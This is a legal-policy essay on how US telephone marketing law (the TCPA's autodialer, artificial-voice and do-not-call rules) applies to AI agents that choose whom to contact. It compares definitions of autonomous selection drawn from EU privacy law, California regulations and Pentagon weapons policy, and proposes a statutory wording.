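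Statistical scoring falls between the search and the agent. A company can train a model on its past buyers, use it to score everyone in the database, and text the 500 people with the highest scores. An employee chose the goal and the number 500, and running the same model again on the same records will produce the same names. But nobody at the company wrote down what makes a person score well, and an employee who examined the model might not be able to explain it. A judge who asked only whether the result was repeatable would call this applying criteria, while one who asked where the criteria came from would say that the model formed them.

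A law that counted only systems that form criteria would also leave out the random dialers that Congress was trying to stop in 1991, because they had no criteria for choosing people. It would leave out Txt Live's shuffle for the same reason.

With both a random dialer and an AI agent, the operator's instructions don't determine who gets the call. The dialer picks by chance and the agent by its own judgment. Whether Txt Live is similar depends on how many customers match the employee's filter. If she asks for 500 recipients and 500 customers match, her filter determines every one of them. If 2,000 match, the program determines which 500 get the bar's text, even though she used the same software and pressed the same button. Under Florida's wording, a judge could call both of these selection, only the second, or neither.

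## What the narrowing left in force: the artificial voice and the do-not-call list

The Facebook decision left so few machines in the autodialer category that a company using an ordinary texting program or predictive dialer can usually disregard the act's autodialer restrictions. Two other rules still apply, regardless of where the caller got a number or what equipment dialed it. One forbids calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice without the consent of the person called, and the other forbids sales calls to numbers that people have put on the do-not-call list.

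### Two rules without a number generator

The voice ban covers ordinary home lines as well as the cell phones and other lines that the autodialer ban protects. It applies even when a person takes part in the call. In 2020 the FCC held that soundboard calls, in which a call center worker listens to the customer and clicks to play recorded replies, use a prerecorded voice. It relied on that decision again in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The clicks that made Hilton's calls to Melanie Glasser manual would not have helped the company if she had picked up and heard a recording.

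The do-not-call rules bar sales calls to numbers on a national registry, which opened in 2003, and require each company to keep its own list of people who have asked it to stop. The rules exempt calls to people who have agreed to them or recently done business with the company. Someone who receives more than one call in twelve months from the same company in breach of the rules can sue for up to $500 a call, or three times that if the company broke them willfully.

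Hilton's thirteen calls to Glasser about vacation properties would have broken these rules, whatever equipment it used, if her number was on the registry and no exception applied. But the rules cover only sales, so they didn't protect Ali Gadelhak, who had registered his number but received survey texts from AT&T. Noah Duguid's login alerts weren't sales messages either, and the voice ban didn't cover them because they were texts.

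The do-not-call rules also apply to home numbers but not business ones, and it is hard to tell which kind a cell phone number is. Brown, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Litigation Pathways*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, object that this uncertainty lets weak suits survive long enough to force a settlement. The Ninth Circuit presumes that a cell phone on the do-not-call list is a home line, but a company can rebut this with evidence such as who pays the bill and how the owner advertises the number. If the roofing company's agent decides that landlords are the best prospects, it will find many who use one phone for both their tenants and their families.

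### Calls in a synthetic voice

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI calls two months earlier, and on February 8 it released a ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act "because a person is not speaking them". No commenter had opposed that conclusion, and 26 state attorneys general supported it. The FCC refused to make an exception for software said to be as good as a live agent. Callers using a synthetic voice need consent and must identify the responsible business at the start of the call. If they are selling something, they must also offer a way to opt out.

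In the roofing example so far, a human salesperson has taken over each answered call. If the agent does the talking instead, every call to a cell phone or home line needs consent, which the company will rarely have because the agent finds people it has never dealt with. The ban on artificial voices therefore blocks one of the agent's most obvious uses, but for a reason unrelated to how it chose the homeowners. A dentist's agent that calls patients from the dentist's own list also needs consent if it uses a synthetic voice. The roofing agent can still pick strangers if a person does the talking.

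A company's AI agent can also text people, since the autodialer ban largely doesn't cover numbers that an agent finds for itself. The company could use these texts to get consent for calls. For example, the agent could text a homeowner to ask whether it may call about her roof and, if she replies yes, call her in a synthetic voice. The text asking permission is probably a sales message, so the do-not-call rules would still limit whom the agent could ask.

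The voice ban has an advantage over the autodialer ban because the recipient can hear the violation. Brown and colleagues, who think courts accept too little evidence, describe a judge who let a suit proceed because the speaker's tone and timing "sounded unnaturally perfect". In another case, the plaintiff had received several messages with the same voice, words and intonation. A good synthetic voice would show neither sign, because it can hesitate like a person and phrase each call differently. The recipient would then be no better able to detect the violation than to tell whether a dialer contained a number generator.

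In August 2024, the FCC proposed rules, published that September in the Federal Register (2024), that would require callers using an AI-generated voice to say so at the start of the call. When asking for consent, callers would also have to tell people that it may cover AI-generated calls. The FCC suggested defining an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call that uses machine learning or similar computing, including large language models, to produce the voice or text that reaches the recipient. The definition would exclude systems that answer calls from customers. The FCC also asked whether it needed a definition at all, since the act already covers artificial voices.

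This definition depends on what produces the words, not on who chose the recipient. A salesperson's call to a homeowner picked by an AI agent would not be AI-generated, but a synthetic-voice appointment reminder would be, even if the dentist's receptionist chose the patient and the time. The part about texts would have little effect, because the disclosure rule would cover AI-written texts only if an autodialer sent them, and since 2021 hardly any texting system has counted as an autodialer.

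The FCC also proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice on the phone. Read literally, the ban makes a man who can't speak liable for $500 if he uses his speech device to call a new acquaintance's cell phone without her prior consent. The smartphone objection therefore applies here too, even though this ban doesn't depend on a device's capacity.

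Comments closed in October 2024, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal since. A year later, the FCC (2025) announced a campaign against robocalls that focused on verifying who is calling.

### Lawsuits and robocalls since 2021

Lawsuits fell after the Supreme Court narrowed the definition. *Turning the TCPA Tide* (Brennan, Sura and colleagues, 2021), another report for the Chamber of Commerce institute, counted 975 federal suits under the act in the six months before the decision and 674 in the six months after. But the fall had begun earlier. WebRecon, a company that tracks consumer lawsuits, counted 90 suits in roughly the first three weeks of August 2020, against 246 in all of August 2019, according to insideARM's *TCPA Filings Way Down So Far August 2020* (2020). The Supreme Court had agreed to hear Facebook's appeal only that July, and WebRecon's counts had been dropping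 by 9 to 15 percent a year since 2016.

The number of suits later recovered, but sources differ on how much. The table compares WebRecon's totals with those from Brown and colleagues and from CompliancePoint's *TCPA Litigation Trends 2025* (2026), a report for telemarketers. The WebRecon figures marked "about" are calculated from the yearly percentage changes it reported.

| Year | Brown and colleagues | WebRecon | CompliancePoint |
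|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,427 | | |
| 2021 | 1,620 | about 1,720 | |
| 2022 | 1,428 | 1,531 | |
| 2023 | 1,534 | about 1,670 | 1,506 |
| 2024 | | 2,788 | 1,641 |
| 2025 | | about 2,810 | 2,628 |

The counts for 2025 are close, but those for 2024 differ. WebRecon counted nearly 2,600 suits in the first eleven months of 2025. CompliancePoint reports that suits rose 60 percent from 2024 to 2025, while WebRecon reports a rise of 0.8 percent, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

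November and December 2024 account for most of the gap. The monthly WebRecon counts in the National Law Review's *TCPA AVALANCHE* (2025) add up to 1,507 for January to October 2024, so an annual total of 2,788 implies nearly 1,300 suits in the last two months. That is more than 600 a month, compared with about 150 a month earlier in the year. Lawyers may have rushed to file that autumn, or WebRecon may have changed how it counted. These figures could be used to date most of the recovery to either 2024 or 2025.

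Class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone who got the same calls, rose more clearly, from 915 in the first ten months of 2024 to 1,807 in the same months of 2025. Through July 2026 they were still almost 10 percent above the same period of 2025, although TCPAWorld's *WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026) reported a steep drop that month.

Lawsuits can increase without an increase in illegal calls, because one firm that finds a profitable kind of claim can raise the national total. CompliancePoint found that a single law firm filed 530 of the 2025 suits, a fifth of the total, and filed nearly all of them in California. People who sued more than once that year brought 54 percent of the suits.

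TCPAWorld's *HUGE INCREASE* (2023) attributed most filings to recorded calls and do-not-call violations, with an occasional autodialer claim, and Skadden's *7th Circuit Finds That the Private Right of Action* (2026) described a wave of do-not-call suits over texts. These defense lawyers' accounts fit the Supreme Court's ruling, which gave plaintiffs' lawyers good reason to move to claims that don't require a number generator. The size of the shift is harder to establish. Brown and colleagues report do-not-call claims in about 1,580 suits in 2021, 1,400 in 2022 and 1,500 in 2023, roughly 98 percent of their total each year. A share that high and steady probably reflects how the database labels cases. They also give no figure for 2020 to compare with these.

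The evidence on robocalls is weaker still. Six months after the decision, Brennan and colleagues reported that robocalls had not increased, although Duguid had predicted a torrent of them. Brown and colleagues then noted that robocalls in Florida rose 17 percent, from 3.75 billion in 2020 to 4.39 billion in 2023, although the state had passed its own law against automated sales calls in 2021. They admit that it is hard to link one legal change to total call volume, but still suggest that the Florida law didn't help consumers. Because the Facebook decision came the same year, somebody on the other side could cite the same increase as evidence that Duguid was right. Neither inference is sound without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The Chamber's reports also argue that the worst callers openly ignore the law, and if so, no definition of an autodialer would much affect how often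 they call.

### Courts stop deferring to the FCC

For years, courts deferred to the FCC's reasonable readings of the act, and Srinivasan had to overcome that deference in 2018. Trial courts hearing private suits also generally treated FCC orders as binding, because a separate federal law sends challenges to those orders straight to the appeals courts.

The Supreme Court removed the first protection in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, and the second in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a TCPA case about faxes. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2026) traces the recent disagreement among courts over text messages to *McLaughlin*.

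In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the FCC's rule that sales callers must get written consent to use an autodialer or an artificial or recorded voice. A customer named Bradford, who had a service plan with Sovereign Pest Control, had sued over the company's recorded calls. The statute requires "prior express consent" and doesn't mention writing, so the court ruled for the company and held that spoken consent is enough for sales calls as well as other calls. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, called the decision one of the first to confront an FCC reading of the act after *Loper Bright*.

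Written consent leaves a document that both sides can examine, but spoken consent may leave only the company's recording or a database entry made by the AI agent that asked for it. A homeowner who denies having agreed could then have to dispute a record that the agent created.

In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the do-not-call provision, which allows a suit by someone who has received more than one such call in a year. The plaintiffs had received texts promoting home sleep tests, even after replying "STOP" or joining the national registry. The court relied on the meaning of the words in 1991, when a telephone was an instrument for reproducing sounds at a distance, which texts don't do. Nearby provisions use a broader term, "telephone solicitation", which includes messages without a voice,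 and the judges presumed that Congress had chosen the narrower one on purpose. Kirkland & Ellis' *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Calls”* (2026) points out that nobody had sent a text message until 1992.

The ruling in *Steidinger* binds only courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. According to Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026), the First, Second, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits have held that texts are calls, the Ninth as recently as January 2026 in *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, so the Supreme Court may have to settle the matter. *Steidinger* also did not change the autodialer ban, though Cooley warns that the same reasoning could remove texts from that too. In Facebook's case, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that a text is a call, because both sides agreed that it was.

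Judges may now also reject the February 2024 ruling on AI voices. It should hold up better than the written-consent rule, because a voice that no person is speaking is artificial as people ordinarily used the word in 1991 and use it now. The Ninth Circuit had already written in 2023 that an artificial voice includes "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence".

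A company's best counterargument would be that an agent holding a conversation isn't delivering a message. This argument would apply only to home lines, where the statute bans calls that use an artificial voice "to deliver a message", because the clause on cell phones doesn't contain those words.

### Rules about the machine and rules about the call

The table shows what a homeowner could sue over if the roofing company's agent found her and contacted her twice in a year without her consent. In this example, the agent is selling roofs and generated no phone numbers.

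| How the agent contacts her | Autodialer ban | Voice ban | Do-not-call rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands the answered call to a salesperson | No | No | Yes, if she registered or asked the company to stop |
| Speaks in a synthetic voice | No | Yes | Yes, if she registered or asked the company to stop |
| Sends texts | No | No | On the same conditions in the Ninth Circuit, but not in the Seventh |

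The homeowner who gets texts in Chicago has no private claim under any of the three federal rules, no matter how many times she replies "STOP", and would have to look to state law. Indiana and Wisconsin, the other two states in the Seventh Circuit, have do-not-call laws that expressly cover texts.

The autodialer ban depends on how the caller's equipment works, while the do-not-call rules depend more on what reached the recipient and whether she had asked not to get it. She can prove most of her case with her own phone records and the date she registered, without an expert to examine the dialer. A company can check the registry before it calls, and it can't avoid the rules by replacing its software. If an AI agent calls a registered number to sell a roof, neither side's case depends on whether a person or the agent chose the homeowner.

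The voice ban falls between the two because it protects people from an effect, having to listen to a machine, but applies based on how the caller produced the sound. That mattered little when anyone could tell a machine's voice from a person's. As synthetic voices improve, the ban increasingly depends on a fact that only the caller knows, so the disclosure the FCC proposed would be useful.

Rules about effect can become outdated too. The do-not-call rules survived every change in dialing equipment, then lost much of their force in three states because Congress had used the word "call" to describe how the message arrives. A definition that covered any sales message to a person's phone number would have avoided this problem, at least until salespeople moved to apps that don't use phone numbers.

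The do-not-call rules also apply only if the recipient has objected and is contacted more than once. An agent could text 100,000 unregistered homeowners once each without breaking the rules. Under a broad definition of an autodialer, the company would have needed every homeowner's consent first. The shift from a rule about the machine to a rule about the call therefore moved the burden of acting from the caller to the recipient, although Congress could write a rule about the call that required consent in advance.

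These rules also don't depend on why the agent picked someone. Suppose it learns that recently widowed homeowners in their eighties sign contracts fastest and starts looking for them in death notices. A salesperson then makes a single, polite call to one of these widows, who never joined the registry. Both rules treat that call like one to a name picked from the phone book, although most people would object to how the agent found her.

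## Candidate definitions for AI agents, tested on the six systems

None of the federal telephone rules takes account of who chose the widow. A law meant to protect her from the agent's choice would first have to define that choice. Legislators wouldn't be starting from nothing, because telephone, privacy and weapons rules already describe automation in five ways. Adapted to systems that contact people, the five definitions read:

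- Mechanism: a system selects targets autonomously if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it contacts.
- Capacity: a system selects targets autonomously if it is able to contact people whom no individual has chosen, whether or not it did so this time.
- Involvement: a system selects targets autonomously if no individual took part in the decision to contact the target.
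- Choice: a system selects targets autonomously if no individual chose the target.
- Effect: the law covers any sales message to a person who hasn't agreed to it, however the sender found her.

An employee who checks the wording of a text and clicks "send" is involved in the decision but may not have chosen the recipients.

The mechanism definition is the autodialer ban as the Supreme Court read it in 2021, and the capacity definition comes from the same statute. A legislature could try to update the mechanism definition by replacing "number generator" with "AI model", much as the FCC's 2024 proposal on AI-generated calls referred to machine learning. That would cover the roofing company's agent, but also a dentist's reminder system that uses a model to guess when patients will pick up. The roofing company could avoid the updated definition by having its agent write a short program that picks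 homeowners by the agent's own criteria, then running the program without the model. Ordinary code would then produce the list, using criteria that no employee had read.

### "Solely" automated decisions

European law relies heavily on the test of human involvement. A 2002 EU directive on electronic privacy requires consent before anyone uses a calling system that works "without human intervention" for marketing. American courts divided over whether a click counts as intervention, and this wording invites the same argument. Similarly, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A business may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes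 them or the person explicitly consents.

Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely" in Article 22, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. On a strict reading, a company could escape the article by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took up the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated OQ's credit score. The agency described its method in outline, withheld the details as a trade secret, and added that its customers made the lending decisions.

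The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons). It relied on the German court's description, in which a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges also wanted to protect people's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its score, and the lender could not have explained a formula it had never seen. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that both the agency and the lender therefore have to comply with Article 22.

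On this reasoning, if the roofing company's employees call almost everyone the agent proposes, the agent has made the decision despite their clicks. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, human involvement made no difference because the humans nearly always followed the score. The weakness of this reasoning is that a high approval rate, like that of the employee who approved 299 of 300 names, doesn't show whether anyone checked. The judges didn't face that problem because nobody had described a bank that checked.

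Two later laws look at what the person did. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. California went further in privacy regulations that the state approved in September 2025, with compliance due from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, and a human reviewer takes a system outside them only if she

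- knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision,
- reviews and analyzes that output along with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

Hilton's employees, who saw a phone number and a button, would fail the second requirement regardless of their authority. The employee who spends two seconds on each homeowner would also fail it, though a business could argue that two seconds is enough time to analyze something, since the regulations set no minimum.

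Neither the European nor the Californian rule would apply to the roofing agent, because both are limited to decisions with serious consequences. California's list covers decisions about loans, housing, education, work and health care, and expressly excludes advertising. In Europe, regulators' guidance on Article 22 treats most targeted advertising as not significant enough to be covered, but allows exceptions, for instance when an advertiser uses what it knows about a person's vulnerabilities. An agent that searches death notices for recent widows is a good candidate for that exception.

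Even a strict reviewer test doesn't specify the reviewer's purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticizes regulators for adding a person to a process without deciding what that person is there to do. Its list of possible roles includes correcting errors, taking responsibility and adding friction to slow the system down. A call center employee who clicks 400 times an hour adds friction but corrects no errors, and a definition that refers only to "involvement" doesn't distinguish between those roles.

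### Who selects the target

The glossary in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the military intends it to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

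A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided she decides what to attack. Similarly, a predictive dialer times its calls, and a click-to-call system points out a target when it brings up the next record. In the directive's terms, neither would be autonomous as long as a person had selected the people on the list.

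The definition dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the 2023 version. But the department defines an operator as a person, so one AI system can't serve as the operator of another.

This definition has aged better than the one Congress wrote for dialers. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that it arguably covers the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunted radar transmitters in the early 1990s. It also fits the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in 2025 and that reportedly uses AI to find and attack targets without an operator. The comparison favors the directive a little, since the Pentagon wrote it for its own use and interprets it itself, and nobody can collect $500 by finding a gap in it.

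The directive defines an autonomous weapon by capacity, as one that "can" select targets, but a semi-autonomous one by how the military intends to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must approve each attack, so Just Security treats them as autonomous weapons run as semi-autonomous ones. To handle this overlap, the department normally requires senior officials to approve a weapon with both modes before development and again before deployment. A weapon that nobody intends to run autonomously needs neither approval. The dispute over Navient's database suggests a similar division, in which capacity determines who must keep records and use determines who is liable.

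It can be as hard to establish how a weapon was used as how a dialer was used. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer disputes that and says a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for CSIS, a Washington research center, argues that officials still apply the directive's definition to the drone or missile, although software earlier in the process increasingly assigns the targets. The paper would extend the definition to "any agent", whether built into a munition or running as the software that commands one. Telephone law has the same problem when an AI agent compiles a list and an ordinary dialer calls it the next day. The U.S. Department of Defense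 also excludes cyberspace capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms from the directive, so it doesn't apply to an agent that decides which computer to break into.

These definitions may not last, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risk that a quick revision would curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI may pick targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026). An operator can formally decide on each target and still approve them as fast as the employee with 300 homeowners.

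Governments have been slower to agree on a definition. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013 and set up a standing group of government experts in 2016. In 2023 the UN called for a binding treaty by 2026, but by 2025 the experts were still discussing draft text, including the definition. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that the parties agreed that November to start developing international rules. The United States has preferred nonbinding measures, and Russia has opposed a binding treaty.

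### Autonomy by degrees

Some laws and proposals treat autonomy as a scale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some independence from human involvement. This is a very low threshold, and the Act's duties depend mostly on what a system is for, not on how autonomous it is. A more useful part of the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A scheduled text campaign therefore falls outside the definition, while a model that has learned from past sales who is likely to buy falls within it. But the definition covers both an AI system that writes the dentist's reminders and one that picks the patients.

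*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without the user's involvement. It proposes five levels, named for the user's role. From lowest to highest autonomy, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who signs off on certain actions, and an observer. The definition separates autonomy from capability, so a simple agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a capable one that must consult its user before each action.

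Under this separation, a phone assistant isn't highly autonomous merely because it could be, which answers the smartphone objection. As a legal test, though, the scale has the weaknesses of the involvement definition. A predictive dialer would rank near the top while running because its users mostly watch, even if they had chosen every person on its list. Two roofing agents could both be at the approver level even though one company's employee approves the homeowners and the other's approves only the message text. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI, so an agent whose choices a second agent approves would count as supervised. They suggest that an outside body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves. Such a certificate could record whether an agent is allowed to find its own targets, which would be more useful to a court than its level.

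Most definitions of "AI agent" come from agency guidance. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute, asked for advice on securing AI agents, which it described as able to plan and take autonomous actions affecting real systems. The same month, Singapore's technology regulator published a governance framework describing agents as able to plan over several steps toward a goal, and advised companies to limit in advance what agents may do and to decide which actions need human approval. In US law, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual" at the time, which is broad enough to include a predictive dialer. All of these definitions would put the dentist's reminder agent and the roofing company's agent in the same class, because both plan and act. They help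 decide what software a law covers, but a separate clause has to deal with target selection.

### The five definitions on the six systems

The table assumes that every system except the event alert is used to sell something to people who haven't agreed to be contacted, and that the four list-based systems contain no unused number generator or AI model. It adds two cases to the original six: an ordinary smartphone, and a version of the AI agent in which an employee clicks to approve each name.

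| System | Mechanism | Capacity | Involvement | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random dialer of 1991 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2. Predictive dialer | No | No | No | No | Covered |
| 3. Click-to-call system | No | No | No | No | Covered |
| 4. Scheduled text campaign | No | No | No | No | Covered |
| 5. Alert on an event | No | No | Covered | No | No |
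| 6. AI agent seeking customers | No | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same agent, with a click for each name | No | Covered | No | Depends on what counts as choosing | Covered |
| Smartphone used to text friends | No | Covered if it has an AI assistant | Covered when it replies automatically | No | No |

The mechanism definition does not cover the agent. The capacity definition does, but it also covers any phone with a capable assistant installed, and the phone's owner can avoid this only by removing the assistant.

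The involvement definition gives some odd results. It covers Facebook's login alerts, since programmers wrote the rule but nobody considers the individual texts, and it covers a phone that replies to messages while its owner is driving. Yet the roofing company can escape it by adding a button. California's reviewer requirements would prevent that, but the definition would still cover the alerts and the phone.

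The effect definition handles the agent and the friends correctly, and no operator can avoid it with a click. If unwanted sales calls are the only concern, it is the best of the five, and requiring consent in advance would protect the widow too. But it treats the agent and the gym's weekly promotion alike, so it offers no basis for duties that make sense only when software picked the person, such as recording why. It also treats a roofer who phones a neighbor on a friend's recommendation as harshly as an agent that phones thousands of strangers. Congress could reasonably adopt an effect rule for nuisance and a choice rule for those extra duties.

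Only the choice definition covers the random dialer and the agent and excludes the other systems. Congress could have used it in 1991, since the dialer would have met it then. It also correctly excludes alerts, but only if the drafter departs from the directive's wording, "selected by an operator." Facebook's users, not its operators, supplied the numbers, so a law with that wording would treat every alert that people sign up for as autonomous.

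### A wording for the choice definition

A legislature could adopt the choice definition in this form:

> A contact is autonomously targeted if a system starts it and no individual chose its target. An individual chose the target only if, before the contact, that individual
>
> 1. picked the target, or approved the system's pick after reviewing the reasons for it, with authority to refuse it; or
> 2. approved a list of identified people, or criteria that others could apply to existing records with the same result, and the system did not then judge which of those people were worth contacting.

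The definition says "individual" rather than "person" because American statutes usually count a company as a person. The roofing company could otherwise argue that it had chosen the homeowners itself by setting the goal. The word also means that approval by a second AI agent doesn't count. Because the system has to start the contact, the definition excludes automatic replies and agents that only answer a business's phone. Under the first clause, a customer who enters her own number for login alerts has picked the target. So has an employee who mistypes a number, and the stranger who gets the message would have to rely on other rules.

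The first clause uses California's standard for a human reviewer and applies it to one decision, so adding a button for each homeowner isn't enough. The company would have to prove the review with records, under the presumption suggested earlier for missing logs.

The second clause needs each of its conditions. A telemarketer in 1991 could limit a random dialer to one area code. That criterion is precise, but it applied to numbers rather than identified people, so the definition still covers the dialer. Without the last condition, the roofing company could avoid the definition by loading a list of all the homeowners in the state and letting the agent pick 500. Txt Live, the bars' texting program, also picked among people who fit, but it did so by shuffling them. The bars were willing to text anyone who passed the filter, and shuffling involves no judgment about who is worth a text, so their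 promotions stay outside the definition.

The main drawback of this wording is that it would cover a good deal of ordinary marketing. A retailer that uses a statistical model to score its customers and texts the 500 with the highest scores is relying on the model to determine who is worth contacting. The SCHUFA judgment treats a lender's reliance on a score in much the same way, and that case also concerned a number whose basis the people using it couldn't see. A retailer could easily avoid being covered by looking at which customers score highest, writing a rule such as "bought twice since January and lives within ten miles", and having a manager approve it.

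A manager who approves the criterion "widowed since March, over 80, owns a house" makes the choice her own, which takes the agent outside the definition even if the choice is a bad one. Her name is then on the criterion, so a complainant can ask her to explain it.

### Broad criteria that a person wrote

The hardest case for this wording is an agent that applies criteria a person wrote in general terms. The roofing company tells its agent to contact "homeowners in the county likely to need a new roof", and a manager signs the instruction. The manager can argue that she chose these homeowners as much as the shop owner chose the customers in her zip code.

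Weapons policy addresses the extreme version. Under Directive 3000.09, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, is not. A commander who orders a drone to attack any tank of that model has therefore not selected the drone's targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has pressed for a treaty, similarly says that someone who activates a weapon with a generalized target profile "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". By analogy, the manager has written a profile and has not selected the targets.

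The analogy would exclude too much if applied to databases. "Any tank of this model" is precise, but the directive still excludes it because no one knows which tanks are in the area, or what is beside them, until the weapon arrives. The shop owner's criterion is equally general, but the records already exist, and she could read the names before anyone got a text. The second clause therefore allows general criteria if others could apply them to existing records with the same result. "Roof over 20 years old, according to county permits, in a town that had hail in May" passes, but "Likely to need a new roof" fails because two people applying it would come up with different names.

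Many instructions fall in between. The manager might write "older homes with recent storm damage" and name the permit records and the weather service's hail reports as sources. The agent then has to decide what "older" and "recent" mean and what to do about houses with no permit on file. Running the agent twice and comparing the lists would be a poor test of whether the instruction settled these questions, because software can give the same answer every time using criteria nobody wrote. Comparing two different agents would be a little better, but models trained on similar material may use the same unstated definition of "older."

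A better test would give the manager 50 records from the county, half of which the agent selected, and have her mark the ones she meant her instruction to cover. If she agrees with the agent on 48, her instruction probably determined the selection. If she agrees on 30, that is little better than chance, and the agent supplied most of the criteria. The test takes an hour, and a company could run it before the first call. It still needs a pass mark, and no principle favors 45 over 40. A manager who knows that liability depends on her answers also has a reason to agree with the agent, so she would have to mark the records before seeing its picks.

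An approval can also go out of date. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. It is unclear under the directive whether they may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, and the commander's original judgment arguably no longer covers them. In the roofing example, a manager approves a list of homeowners in June. By September some have sold their houses, and the agent looks up the new owners and calls them. The manager chose neither these people nor any criterion that includes them, so under the proposed wording those calls are autonomously targeted. Under the directive, a weapon that can't finish within the time and area its commanders intended must stop or get further input from an operator. A law on contacts could likewise make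 approvals expire after 30 or 60 days.

A company that can't tell in advance whether an instruction is specific enough can use the first clause instead. If an employee spends 30 seconds on each of 300 homeowners, reading why the agent proposed them and striking out the ones she wouldn't call, the work takes two and a half hours and costs $45 at $18 an hour. Businesses will still object to the uncertainty, but with less reason than they had under the old human-intervention test.

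## Who made the call: operators, sellers and platforms

A definition of autonomous targeting would settle which contacts a law covers, but not who is liable when one of them breaks the rules. Judges in the autodialer cases seldom had to separate these questions. If the equipment wasn't an autodialer, nobody was liable, and if it was, the plaintiff had usually sued the business that wanted the message sent. Jordan Marks, for example, sued the gym rather than Textmunication, whose platform sent the texts.

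Several companies are often involved in a single call. A roofing company might hire a call center, which rents its dialing software from a third company, and each can claim that another made the call. The TCPA forbids any person to "make" certain calls to cell phones or "initiate" certain calls to home lines. Congress defined neither verb, and the FCC gives them the same meaning.

### Taking the steps to place a call

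The FCC's main ruling on this question came out of disputes over Dish Network, a satellite television company that sold subscriptions partly through independent retailers. In 2007 Philip Charvat sued EchoStar, which then ran the business, over 30 calls, 27 of them recorded. A federal judge in Ohio ruled for the company, partly because the retailers alone decided "whom to solicit". In 2009 the federal government and four states brought a similar case in Illinois, and the judge refused to dismiss it. Both lawsuits led to requests for the FCC's view, which it gave in its *Declaratory Ruling* (2013).

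The states argued that Dish had initiated the retailers' calls itself, because to initiate something is to cause it to begin, and nobody would have made these calls if Dish hadn't been paying for new customers. The FCC thought this reading went too far, because a manufacturer would then initiate every call made by a store that resells its products. It ruled that a person initiates a call by taking "the steps necessary to physically place" it, which a seller normally doesn't do when it hires a telemarketer. The FCC allowed for an exception when a seller is deeply involved in a specific call, for example by giving the telemarketer comprehensive instructions on when and how to make it.

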